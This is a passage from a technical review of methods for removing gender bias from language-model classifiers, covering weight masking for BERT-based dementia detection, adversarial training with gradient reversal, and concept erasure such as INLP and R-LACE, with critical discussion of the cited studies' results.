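Another possible cause is that 14 of the 39 men with cognitive impairment in the balanced sample had a severe form, compared with 5 of the 39 women. Severe impairment should be easier to detect, so a classifier could rank men more accurately without using gender. This would not readily explain why the classifier misclassified more healthy women than healthy men.

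Similar differences occur with other illnesses. In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026), models trained on data balanced by sex and disease still performed unequally. On the larger datasets, they were significantly better than chance for women but not for men.

The shift experiments provide better evidence that BERT-base used gender as a shortcut. On both datasets, AUPRC fell as the training value of α moved away from 1 in either direction, and the FPR gap was larger under extreme shifts. A classifier that did not use gender should be much less sensitive to these shifts. However, the more extreme samples contain fewer distinct transcripts in the smaller groups, which could also lower performance.

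### How deep the masks can go

Masking only the head did little to reduce confounding in either dataset. This is unsurprising because gender probably affects many of the numbers the head receives, and the mask cuts off only 15% of them.

Also masking the upper layers left AUPRC about the same, and in some cases raised it above the unmasked model's. A rise is plausible on the shifted test sets, where relying on gender causes errors. It could also be due to chance, and Sheng and colleagues say the pattern needs further study.

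Performance fell noticeably only when the masks reached the lower layers. With larger masks of 25% or 35%, it fell sharply after only a few layers were masked. Masks of 5% still reduced the FPR gap substantially in some configurations, so the best mask size seems to depend on the data.

The embedding table was the most sensitive part of the model. Removing even a small share of its weights changed the results drastically, and the researchers don't explain why. The way the method selects weights may be the reason. Training changes the vectors of words that occur in the training texts and leaves the rest almost untouched. Fifteen percent of the table equals the complete vectors of about 4,600 word pieces. The DementiaBank data include only 98 healthy people, who all described the same picture and probably used far fewer word pieces than that. If so, the mask would remove almost every number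 in the vector of every word they used, leaving the model with almost no information about the text.

If this is right, the result shows little about where BERT stores gender information. A fixed percentage would also be a poor rule for the embedding table, where most of the weights belong to words that never appear in the transcripts. The explanation fits the picture descriptions better than the Carolinas interviews, which cover more topics and so use a wider vocabulary.

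### Results of the Dual Filter

For the Dual Filter, Sheng and colleagues tried every whole-number k from 0% to 60% and plotted AUPRC and the FPR gap against the share of weights removed. As an example of a good compromise they choose the intersection mask on DementiaBank, with α = 0.2 in training and 10% of the weights removed:

| Measure | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.82 | 0.80 |
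| FPR gap | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Sheng and colleagues' June 2025 preprint reported the same values, 0.83 and 0.23, for the unmasked and masked models.

Masking reduces accuracy only slightly. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.5, and the masked model keeps more than 90% of the unmasked model's advantage over guessing. The FPR gap almost disappears. The parity gap on DementiaBank also falls substantially under both masking methods in every training configuration.

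The researchers say that performance held up while fairness improved "in certain intervals" of mask size, but they identified these intervals from test results. A hospital would have to choose k and the type of mask in advance. Its validation data would normally have the same link between gender and dementia as its training data, so it would reveal little about how a mask performs when that link changes.

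For the same number of removed weights, the intersection and difference masks preserved AUPRC better than the Extended Confounding Filter did. The union mask did about as well as the Extended Confounding Filter or slightly worse. Sheng and colleagues infer that it is harmful to remove all gender-related weights without considering their role in detecting dementia.

A simpler possible explanation is that the intersection and difference masks include many weights that changed less, and removing those may do less damage. To remove 10% of the weights, the union mask takes the 10% that changed most in the gender copy. The intersection mask keeps only those that are also on the dementia list, so it needs longer lists to reach the same total. If each list held a fraction k of the weights and the two lists were unrelated, they would share k² of all the weights, so k would have to be about 32% for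 an intersection of 10%. With more overlap, a smaller k is enough, but it is always above 10% unless the lists are identical.

It is also odd that AUPRC held up under both masks. The intersection mask removes weights that changed a lot while the model learned to detect dementia, so one would expect it to reduce AUPRC more than the difference mask does. Perhaps BERT-base has so many spare weights that it matters little which 10% are removed.

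### Overlap between dementia and gender weights

Sheng and colleagues also used the Jaccard index to measure how similar the two lists were in each matrix, with each list containing the 15% of weights that changed most in that copy. The index is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 if the lists share no weights and 1 if they are identical. In the ten-weight example, two weights are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the index is 2/6 = 0.33.

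In the lower layers, the overlap was greatest in the attention block, especially in its value and output matrices. In the higher layers, the feed-forward matrices overlapped more, with a jump at layer 12. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores information throughout the network, in different components at different depths. They describe the weights for dementia and gender as entangled, which would explain why removing gender information lowers accuracy somewhat.

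They do not give the overlap expected by chance, which for two unrelated lists of 15% would be a Jaccard index of 0.15/(2 − 0.15), or about 0.08. Their chart scales run to 0.35 or 0.40, so the most similar matrices probably overlap several times more than chance.

This still does not show that the shared weights carry information about both gender and dementia. The two copies start from the same pretrained weights and train on similar texts, and some weights may change in almost any fine-tuning. The pattern was much the same at α = 1, where gender does not help to predict dementia, which suggests that these general causes explain a good part of the overlap. Training a third copy on a task unrelated to both gender and dementia would have shown how much they explain.

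### Comparison with ConGater and ModDiffy

The researchers compared their methods with ConGater and ModDiffy, which add trainable modules to a network to control its use of a protected attribute. They ran this comparison at only one setting, α = 3 in training and 1/3 in testing, and plotted AUPRC against the FPR gap for each method.

| Dataset | Best trade-off |
|---|---|
| DementiaBank | Dual Filter with the difference mask |
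| Carolinas | Extended Confounding Filter |

On both datasets, the new masking methods did better overall than ConGater, ModDiffy and the original Confounder Filtering, but the comparison favours them. Sheng and colleagues tried five settings each for ConGater and ModDiffy, and otherwise kept the default configurations. They tried 61 values of k for each of the Dual Filter's three masks. When results vary by chance, the best of 61 attempts tends to look better than the best of five, even if the methods are equally good.

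The researchers consider the larger number of settings an advantage because users can choose a compromise more precisely. The extra settings are convenient, since changing k requires no retraining. But the best masking method differs between the two datasets, and the paper gives no rule for choosing one in advance.

### Repeated transcripts and few healthy people

A configuration needs 750 examples and DementiaBank has only 290 transcripts, so many appear more than once. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their findings. Repetition is worst in the groups that an extreme α enlarges. With α = 0.2 in training, the three sets together require about 262 examples of healthy women, but the data include only 57 such women, so each would appear between four and five times on average. In the Carolinas data, the same setting requires about 262 interviews with men who have dementia, but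 there are only 29, so each would appear about nine times.

The researchers do not say whether they kept the training and test speakers separate. If they split the speakers between the two sets before resampling, the repeated transcripts would mainly reduce the variety of the data. If they drew each set independently from all 290 DementiaBank transcripts, about half of the test examples at α = 0.2 would also appear in the training set, and a model could classify those correctly by memorising the training transcripts.

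The danger is greater in the Carolinas data, which have between five and six interviews per person. Even without exact copies, a model could identify a speaker from details such as a home town or former job, and predict the diagnosis it had learned from another interview. Speaker identity would then also be a confounder, possibly a stronger one than gender.

The test sets are also too small to estimate the FPR gap precisely. With α = 0.2 in training, five sixths of the 75 women in the test set have dementia, which leaves 12 or 13 healthy women. One more false positive among them raises their rate by 0.08, and a rate of about 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.11. A measured gap of 0.03 is compatible with a true gap of 0.1 or more. The reductions at other mask sizes and on the Carolinas data make a real effect more likely, but all the points on one curve may depend on the same few people.

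### What the measures could miss

AUPRC depends only on how the classifier ranks people, while the false positive rate depends on a threshold. If a mask lowers every score below the threshold without changing the ranking, AUPRC stays the same and the false positive rate is zero for both women and men, so the FPR gap vanishes. On a plot of AUPRC against the FPR gap, this classifier would appear accurate and fair, although it no longer detects anyone.

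The parity gap has a similar weakness, because Sheng and colleagues compute it from probabilities. A mask that pushes every probability towards the same value will shrink the gap even if the classifier still ranks people partly by gender. Zeroing ten million weights without further training could well have such effects. The paper does not report the true positive rates for women and men, which would help to rule these effects out.

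Like the 2019 experiments, the 2025 experiments lack a control that masks randomly chosen weights, so the smaller FPR gap may not depend on which weights the mask removes. This omission is more serious because the intersection and difference masks show similar resilience even though they share no weights at any given k.

The researchers also did not train an attacker to predict gender after masking. Unlike the 2019 method, the 2025 methods change the encoder, so leakage could fall, stay the same or rise. Without this test, it is unclear whether the masks remove gender information or only reduce its effect on the output.

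### Missing comparisons and later work

All the results come from one model, BERT-base. Sheng and colleagues expect both methods to work with any transformer, and with confounders that have more than two values, but they tested neither claim. They also did not compare their methods with plain adversarial training or concept erasure, so the study cannot show whether masking is better than changing the representation.

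The 2025 paper left out a simpler alternative, reweighting. This method weights each training example by the frequency its combination of gender and diagnosis would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. With α = 0.2, women with dementia make up 1/12 of the training data, compared with an expected 1/4, so each counts three times. Healthy women make up 5/12, so each counts 0.6 times. In the reweighted data, gender no longer predicts dementia. Reweighting requires the gender of every training speaker, which was known in these experiments.

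There is some evidence that reweighting works for this kind of task. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi et al., 2026) compared several ways of reducing bias in two models that detect cognitive impairment from speech, using recordings of 2,058 people. Reweighting gave the most consistent improvements. Among people aged 80 and over, it raised the true positive rate from about 46% to about 59% in one model and 55% in the other. The paper also tested adversarial training and several ways of adding examples from disadvantaged groups, but not weight masking.

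Age may be a bigger problem than gender in the Pittsburgh corpus. In the sample that Gulzar and colleagues used, 74% of people over 65 had dementia, compared with 39% of younger people. That is a ratio of 1.9, and the corresponding ratio for women and men is about 1.3. A mask for gender could leave a classifier's reliance on age unchanged. Sheng and colleagues suggest extending their methods to other clinical variables, but as of December 2026 no one appears to have published such an extension or independently replicated their results.

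## Adversarial training to hide gender from the classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove gender information while the encoder is still learning, whereas Confounder Filtering and its successors remove weights after the classifier has learned its task. A second classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict gender from the encoder's representation, and the training loss penalizes the encoder when the adversary succeeds. Ideally, the representation keeps everything the head needs for the task but no information that distinguishes women from men.

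### Two opposed objectives

Let h be the encoder, c the head and a the adversary. For a text x with task label y and gender s, there are two losses:

L_task = L(y, c(h(x)))

L_gender = L(s, a(h(x)))

Training changes the head's weights to reduce L_task and the adversary's weights to reduce L_gender. It changes the encoder's weights to reduce

L_task − λ L_gender,

so the encoder improves when the head predicts well and the adversary predicts badly. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the adversary's failure counts. Researchers describe this as a game between two players because a gain for the adversary is a loss for the encoder. Training should end at a balance where neither can improve by changing its own weights alone.

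Standard software minimises a single loss for the whole network, which doesn't fit this objective. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved the problem with a gradient-reversal layer. They wanted networks that had learned from one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another, such as photographs, so their adversary predicted the kind of image. To hide gender, the layer goes between the encoder and an adversary that predicts gender, and each training step runs as follows:

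1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into representations.
2. The head predicts the task label. The reversal layer passes the representations on unchanged, and the adversary predicts gender.
3. The software computes the gradients, which show how each weight affects the losses. It works backwards from the predictions to the encoder.
4. The head and the adversary each change their weights to reduce their own loss.
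5. Where the adversary's gradient passes back through the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the gradient from the head and changes its weights accordingly.

With θ for the encoder's weights and η for the step size, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − η (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_gender/∂θ).

Suppose the representation is a single number r, and the adversary multiplies it by a weight of 0.5 to score how likely the author is to be a woman. For a woman's text with r = 2, the score is 1, or a probability of 73%. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to r is (0.73 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.13. Ordinary training would increase r and make the text easier to recognise as a woman's. With λ = 1, the layer changes the gradient to +0.13, so the encoder reduces r instead. For a man's text with r = −2, the encoder increases r, so the two texts move closer together.

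If the encoder overshoots, it gives women's texts negative values of r and men's texts positive values. The adversary then gets every writer's gender wrong until its weight changes sign, even though r still identifies gender perfectly. An adversary that fails during training is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has removed gender information. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the adversary's loss measures how similar the groups' representations are only if the adversary is optimal for the current encoder, and the encoder keeps changing.

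### Choosing λ

With λ = 0, the encoder trains as if there were no adversary. A larger λ pushes the encoder harder to hide gender, which usually lowers task performance somewhat. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies the method to RoBERTa with strengths from 0 to 1.

Papers define λ in two ways. Ganin and Lempitsky's layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, so λ affects only the encoder. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's loss, so λ also affects the adversary. Under plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.1 makes the adversary's steps ten times smaller, but common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel this effect.

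Finding a good value can be difficult. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because training quickly diverges with the wrong settings. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a study of voice recordings, values from 0.2 to 5 gave a clear trade-off between recognising speakers and hiding their gender, age and accent. Nonlinear attackers still recovered some of this information at high values.

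### Hiding gender in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known test of adversarial training on text. Their gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators determined gender from users' names and photographs, and age from their birth dates or when they started a degree. Elazar and Goldberg also used a separate collection of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, and treated these labels as a proxy for race.

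The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The head and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Elazar and Goldberg trained on about 160,000 tweets per experiment, balanced for both the task label and the protected attribute. The attacker they trained afterwards had the same architecture and training data as the adversary.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy without and with adversary | Attacker's accuracy without and with adversary | Adversary's distance from 50% |
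|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% | 0.5 points |
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% | 0.4 points |
| Is the sentiment positive? | Race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% | 3.9 points |

For gender, the method lowered task accuracy by 1.9 points and reduced leakage only from 10.1 to 8.5 points. It worked better for race in the sentiment task, where leakage fell by more than half. In three of the four experiments, the adversary's accuracy was within a point of random guessing, so anyone who looked only at that accuracy would have concluded that the attribute was gone.

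The attacker had one advantage over the adversary because the encoder no longer changed while the attacker learned. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had merely memorised how to hide the attribute in its training tweets. If so, an attacker should fail on those tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. The attackers still predicted gender with 58.1% accuracy.

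To locate the leak, they combined parts of two encoders, one trained without adversaries and one trained with five. An attacker predicted race with 67.8% accuracy when only the LSTM came from the encoder trained without adversaries, and with 59.3% when only the word vectors did. Most of the leakage therefore came from the LSTM. Rare words may also have contributed, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. Such words appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry.

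### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer, increasing λ, or using several adversaries with different starting weights. These are some of the results for gender:

| Adversary | Task accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 10.1 points |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 75.6% | 8.5 points |
| 8,000 hidden units | 75.7% | 5.4 points |
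| λ = 1.5 | 75.6% | 4.9 points |
| λ = 5 | 73.6% | 6.5 points |
| Five adversaries | 74.3% | 4.1 points |

Using five adversaries removed more than half of the gender leakage and lowered task accuracy by 3.2 points. This was the lowest leakage among 14 configurations, so part of the advantage may be due to chance. For race in the sentiment task, larger hidden layers did not reduce leakage, and five adversaries reduced it only from 6.0 to 4.8 points. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. The main task also failed to train with ten adversaries.

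When the training data linked race to sentiment, leakage was 23.5 points without an adversary, 10.6 with one and 8.6 with five. Task accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 76.8% with one and 71.5% with five. Adding adversaries does not reliably reduce leakage, since two adversaries left 20.8 points.

With λ = 2, the attacker guessed gender correctly only 42.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Elazar and Goldberg count this as 7.2 points of leakage, because reversing every guess would make the attacker right 57.2% of the time. But an attacker can fall this far below chance only if the patterns it learned from the training tweets tend to indicate the opposite gender in the test tweets. Some of the patterns may therefore have been specific to the sample.

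### Attackers tested on new authors

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, examined this possibility in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). The original experiment split one collection of tweets at random. If the same person's tweets are in both parts, an attacker can learn to recognise the author. Repeated interviews in the dementia data cause the same problem.

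Barrett and colleagues tested the attackers on 10,000 tweets by users who did not appear in the training data. They also used tweets by 100 other users, a second set of tweets with gender labels, and blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Each test set had equal numbers of texts by women and men.

| Test data | Attacker's accuracy on gender, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy on gender, with adversary |
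|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other users | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Second set of labelled tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media posts | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Leakage within the original collection was smaller than before, though training on 12,000 fewer tweets may explain part of the difference. Leakage almost disappeared outside that collection, even without an adversary. The results for age were similar, except that the attacker still reached 55.1% on blogs after adversarial training.

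Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to guess whether a woman or a man had written each of the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between women's and men's tweets. The researchers concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to the sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Barrett and colleagues trained every attacker on the original tweets and then applied it to other data. Its failure on hotel reviews shows that the cues it learned do not transfer. An attacker trained on representations of hotel reviews might find other cues, and a head trained on reviews could use them too. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not show whether adversarial training works well, and do not contradict Elazar and Goldberg's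 main finding that it sometimes fails to remove an attribute.

For anyone measuring leakage, the practical lesson is to keep each author's texts on one side of the split.

### Adversaries at different depths: an image study

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, by Tianlu Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), is a different paper from the one on confounder filtering and is about images, not text. It studied networks that recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and actions in imSitu, a similar collection.

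Their measures allow for the gender information in the correct labels: in COCO, for example, photographs of plates show women more often than men. Tianlu Wang and colleagues define dataset leakage as an attacker's accuracy in predicting gender from the true labels, and model leakage as its accuracy in predicting gender from the network's output scores. Both are raw accuracies, with 50% as chance. To compare them fairly, the researchers add random errors to the true labels until these are as inaccurate as the network's predictions. Bias amplification is the difference that remains:

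amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same F1 score.

F1 combines precision and recall into one score. On COCO, the attacker predicted gender correctly 70.46% of the time from the network's outputs and 60.53% of the time from equally inaccurate labels, an amplification of 9.93 percentage points.

Balancing the data did not reduce amplification. In a subset with 3,078 images of each gender, where each object appeared about equally often with women and men, the true labels revealed little about gender, but amplification was still 10.37 points. Tianlu Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes and are more often photographed with women, a network may use children as a sign of cooking even when equal numbers of women and men cook.

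They then placed adversaries at three depths in the network. The first worked on the image itself, where a separate network learned to black out the parts that revealed gender. The other two worked on the outputs of the fourth and fifth convolutional blocks, which extract visual features.

| Position of adversary | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
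| None | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Image | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Fourth block | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Fifth block | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

The fifth block, the last before the classification layer, gave the best trade-off. Amplification fell by more than half on COCO and by two thirds on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.21 and 2.26 points respectively. For comparison, blacking out everyone in the COCO photographs left 5.29 points of amplification and reduced F1 to 41.81.

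The paper once describes these as reductions in model leakage, but model leakage fell less, from 70.46% to 64.92% on COCO. The attackers saw only the output scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much gender information remained inside the network. A more recent image study, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), reports a similar loss of accuracy from adversarial training, between 0.7% and 1.3%.

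### Diverse adversaries

Several adversaries may all learn the same cues. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) adds a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' internal representations, so that each detects different signs of the protected attribute. The paper tests this on race and sentiment in tweets, not on gender. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English had one sentiment and 80% of those in Standard American English had the other, while the test data were balanced.

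| Training method | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Attacker on last hidden layer | Attacker on output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Accuracy rose because race was a misleading shortcut on the balanced test data. The true-positive-rate gap also shrank considerably, but the attacker on the last hidden layer predicted race almost as well as before. The networks' predictions therefore depended less on race, although the last hidden layer still encoded it.

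Han and colleagues attribute this partly to their pretrained encoder, which they kept frozen, so only the two layers after it could learn to hide race. The adversaries may also have learned too slowly to detect information that a simple linear attacker later found, because their learning rate was a tenth of the main network's. Raising λ to increase the adversarial pressure did not solve the problem, since the gaps between the groups began to grow again when λ exceeded about 16.

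The best comparison for gender comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, an open-source library of methods for reducing bias. They trained occupation classifiers on Bias in Bios, ran each method five times, and computed a fairness score from the differences in true positive rates, where 100 means no difference.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 82.25% | 85.11 |
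| One adversary | 81.66% | 90.74 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 81.85% | 90.64 |
| Balancing the training data | 83.83% | 90.54 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about half a point and removed more than a third of the measured unfairness. Diversity made no clear difference. Balancing the numbers of women and men within occupations was about as fair and more accurate, so reducing this unfairness didn't require an adversary. This doesn't contradict Tianlu Wang and colleagues, who measured how much outputs reveal gender rather than how error rates differ.

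Ordinary adversarial training also penalises the encoder for gender information that the label itself carries. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, therefore gave the adversary the true label as well as the representation. The adversary can then use the label directly to predict gender, so training penalises the encoder only for gender information that the representation adds to the label.

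They tested this on biographies with four groups, defined by gender and the wealth of the person's country. When they allowed validation accuracy to fall by up to 5%, the fairness score rose from 55.5 to 62.0 with an ordinary adversary and to 63.7 with the new one. Test accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2% with the ordinary adversary and to 77.6% with the new one. The differences between the two adversaries are smaller than the variation between runs. In the fairlib comparison for gender alone, diverse adversaries that also received the label scored 88.96 for fairness, lower than those without the label.

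### Making the adversary uncertain

The reversed gradient rewards an encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, which can leave gender in the representation with the signs reversed. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, instead reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain. Their Adversarial Scrubber adds a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the head. Each training step first updates the adversary to predict gender. It then updates BERT, the scrubber and the head to reduce

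L_task − λ₁ H,

where H is the entropy of the adversary's prediction. For two genders, entropy is highest when the adversary assigns each a probability of 50%.

They also tried penalizing the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct gender. As expected, with only two genders, the scrubber learned to make the adversary choose the opposite gender, and a new attacker could still recover the correct one. They used this penalty only on a dataset with three gender labels.

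On Elazar and Goldberg's task of predicting mentions, the method reduced gender leakage from 18.5 to 0.8 points while task accuracy barely changed, from 89.7% to 89.8%. This is much better than Elazar and Goldberg's result, even though the encoder initially leaked more. Most of the removal happened in the scrubber. An attacker reached an F1 of 62.3 for gender on BERT's own output and 48.6 on the scrubber's output, compared with 50 for random guessing. Reusing the encoder without the scrubber would therefore bring back much of the leakage.

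The method can also hide two attributes at once. With one adversary for gender and one for age, the F1 score for predicting gender fell from 69.3 to 54.4 and the score for age from 66.5 to 53.8, with no loss on the main task. But the tweets came from the collection that Barrett and colleagues had criticised, and the paper does not mention separating the authors.

The results on biographies are harder to believe. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report an F1 of 99.9 for predicting one of 28 occupations, whereas the classifiers in fairlib reached an accuracy of about 82%. One possible explanation is that the test biographies overlapped with those used to train BERT. The F1 for predicting gender was 62.3 without an adversary and 57.1 with the scrubber. A representation that identifies almost every occupation should let an attacker guess gender from occupation alone, so the 57.1 may be low because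 the attacker was weak.

### Biased hiring scores

The labels in the experiments so far were meant to be correct, but recruitment data may contain scores that already discriminate. A model trained on such scores can learn to reproduce the discrimination from gender cues in a CV. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez et al., 2025) tests whether an adversary prevents this. It uses 24,000 synthetic CVs that combine real biographies with invented qualifications. Each CV has two scores, a fair one and one that is biased against women.

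They kept BERT frozen, trained a small network on the biased scores, and attached an adversary to its first layer, with λ = 0.1. They then selected the 500 candidates with the highest predicted scores and counted how many were also in the top 500 by fair score.

| Training of BERT-based model | Women on shortlist | Best women found | Best men found | Best candidates found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
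| Fair scores | 51.4% | 79.6% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 54.8% | 87.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, with adversary | 45.8% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 83.0% |
| Biased scores, gendered words removed | 49.2% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 75.4% |

The adversary made the shortlist fairer and better, because the model's use of gender had moved its scores away from the fair ones. Removing gendered words balanced the shortlist more closely than the adversary did but found fewer of the best candidates. The results with RoBERTa followed the same pattern. Surprisingly, the adversary did better than training on the fair scores themselves, though chance may have contributed, since Peña and colleagues report only one result for each configuration. A plot of the representations still showed separate groups of women and men within each occupational sector.

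In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) repeated the comparison on the same CVs with nine language models. Their adversary made shortlists of 100 candidates more balanced for every model. With RoBERTa, the ratio of women to men rose from 0.30 to 0.67. Removing names, pronouns and titles instead raised it to 0.72, and gave a more balanced shortlist than the adversary for all nine models.

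Adding an adversary after removing the words had mixed effects. The ratio fell to 0.64 with RoBERTa but rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with MPNet, a similar language model. Classifiers could still predict gender from the edited CVs with 75% to 80% accuracy, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend adversarial training as a supplement to editing the text. Neither recruitment study trained a new attacker on the representations after adversarial training, so it is unknown how much gender information the representations still contained.

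## Erasing gender from finished representations, tested on occupation prediction

Adversarial training changes the encoder, so it requires access to the encoder's weights and another round of training. Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms its representations so that attackers can no longer read gender from them, while changing everything else as little as possible. A new head then learns the task from the transformed representations.

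The usual test is occupation prediction on the Bias in Bios dataset. About 54% of the people in it are men, so an attacker that always guesses "man" is right 54% of the time. One that guesses from occupation alone is right 62% of the time. A classifier that always predicts "professor" gets about 30% of the occupations right. Researchers use different encoders, data splits and attackers, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Each table below therefore comes from a single paper.

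### Partial removal can make a classifier less fair

The first erasure methods worked on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words at the input of a network. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and others published the procedure that became standard. It finds a gender direction from the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she". It then removes the component along this direction from the vectors of neutral words, such as "nurse", but keeps it for words that refer to a gender.

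In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) examined how this affects an occupation classifier. They trained the same recurrent network with ordinary word vectors, with debiased ones, and with a more strongly debiased version that treats every word as neutral and gives both words of a pair, such as "he" and "she", the same vector. For comparison, they trained a network on biographies without the gendered words. They then tested how well a linear attacker could predict gender from each network's last hidden layer.

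| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Average true-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 86% | 0.091 |
| Ordinary, gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 68% | 0.070 |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 88% | 0.119 |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 66% | 0.069 |

Standard debiasing increased the gap by almost a third. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components normally obscure the signal from the few gendered words. The standard procedure removes this noise, so the gendered words stand out more. Prost and colleagues checked this by averaging the gender components of the words in each biography. The averages for women's and men's biographies overlapped heavily when calculated from all words, but separated clearly when calculated from only the gendered words.

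Strong debiasing reduced the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Deleting the gendered words was about as fair but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because it leaves the sentences incomplete. The attacker's 66% is only slightly above the 62% possible from occupation alone, although a nonlinear attacker might have done better.

Most of the benefit came from merging the pairs. Merging alone reduced the gap to 0.080, while removing the gender direction from all words without merging increased it to 0.103. A single direction chosen by hand evidently misses much of the difference between words like "he" and "she".

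### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works on any set of representations x that have gender labels:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It scores each text by the weighted sum w·x, where w is the list of its weights.
2. Remove from every representation the part that affects this score:

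   x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w.

Removing a gender classifier's direction from the representations makes its score 0 for every text, so that classifier can no longer distinguish women from men. The method then trains a new classifier on the changed representations and removes its direction in the same way. It stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

The method is named after the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors with w·x = 0. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove at most n dimensions. To apply INLP to a trained occupation classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder, project its output and retrain only the head, because the old head may depend on the removed directions.

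Even when gender can't be predicted across a whole set of biographies, it may still be predictable within one occupation. For example, a phrase might be more common among male nurses than female ones, but more common among female surgeons than male ones. The phrase may not predict gender over the whole dataset, but it does within either occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen occupation, which helps hide gender within occupations as well.

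They first tried INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women, and 7,500 neutral words. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But the number of rounds also depends on how the method chooses its directions. Let δ be the average representation of women minus that of men. Linear guardedness requires δ to be zero. After one round, the remaining difference is

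δ − (w·δ / w·w) w,

which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. A trained classifier usually picks a somewhat different direction because it also takes account of how the numbers vary together. Part of the difference then survives, and the next classifier can use it.

### One direction is enough against linear attackers

R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), searches for the best directions to remove instead of collecting them one by one. It sets up a game in which one player chooses a projection P and the other trains a linear attacker on the projected representations:

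max over P, min over w of L(s, w·Px).

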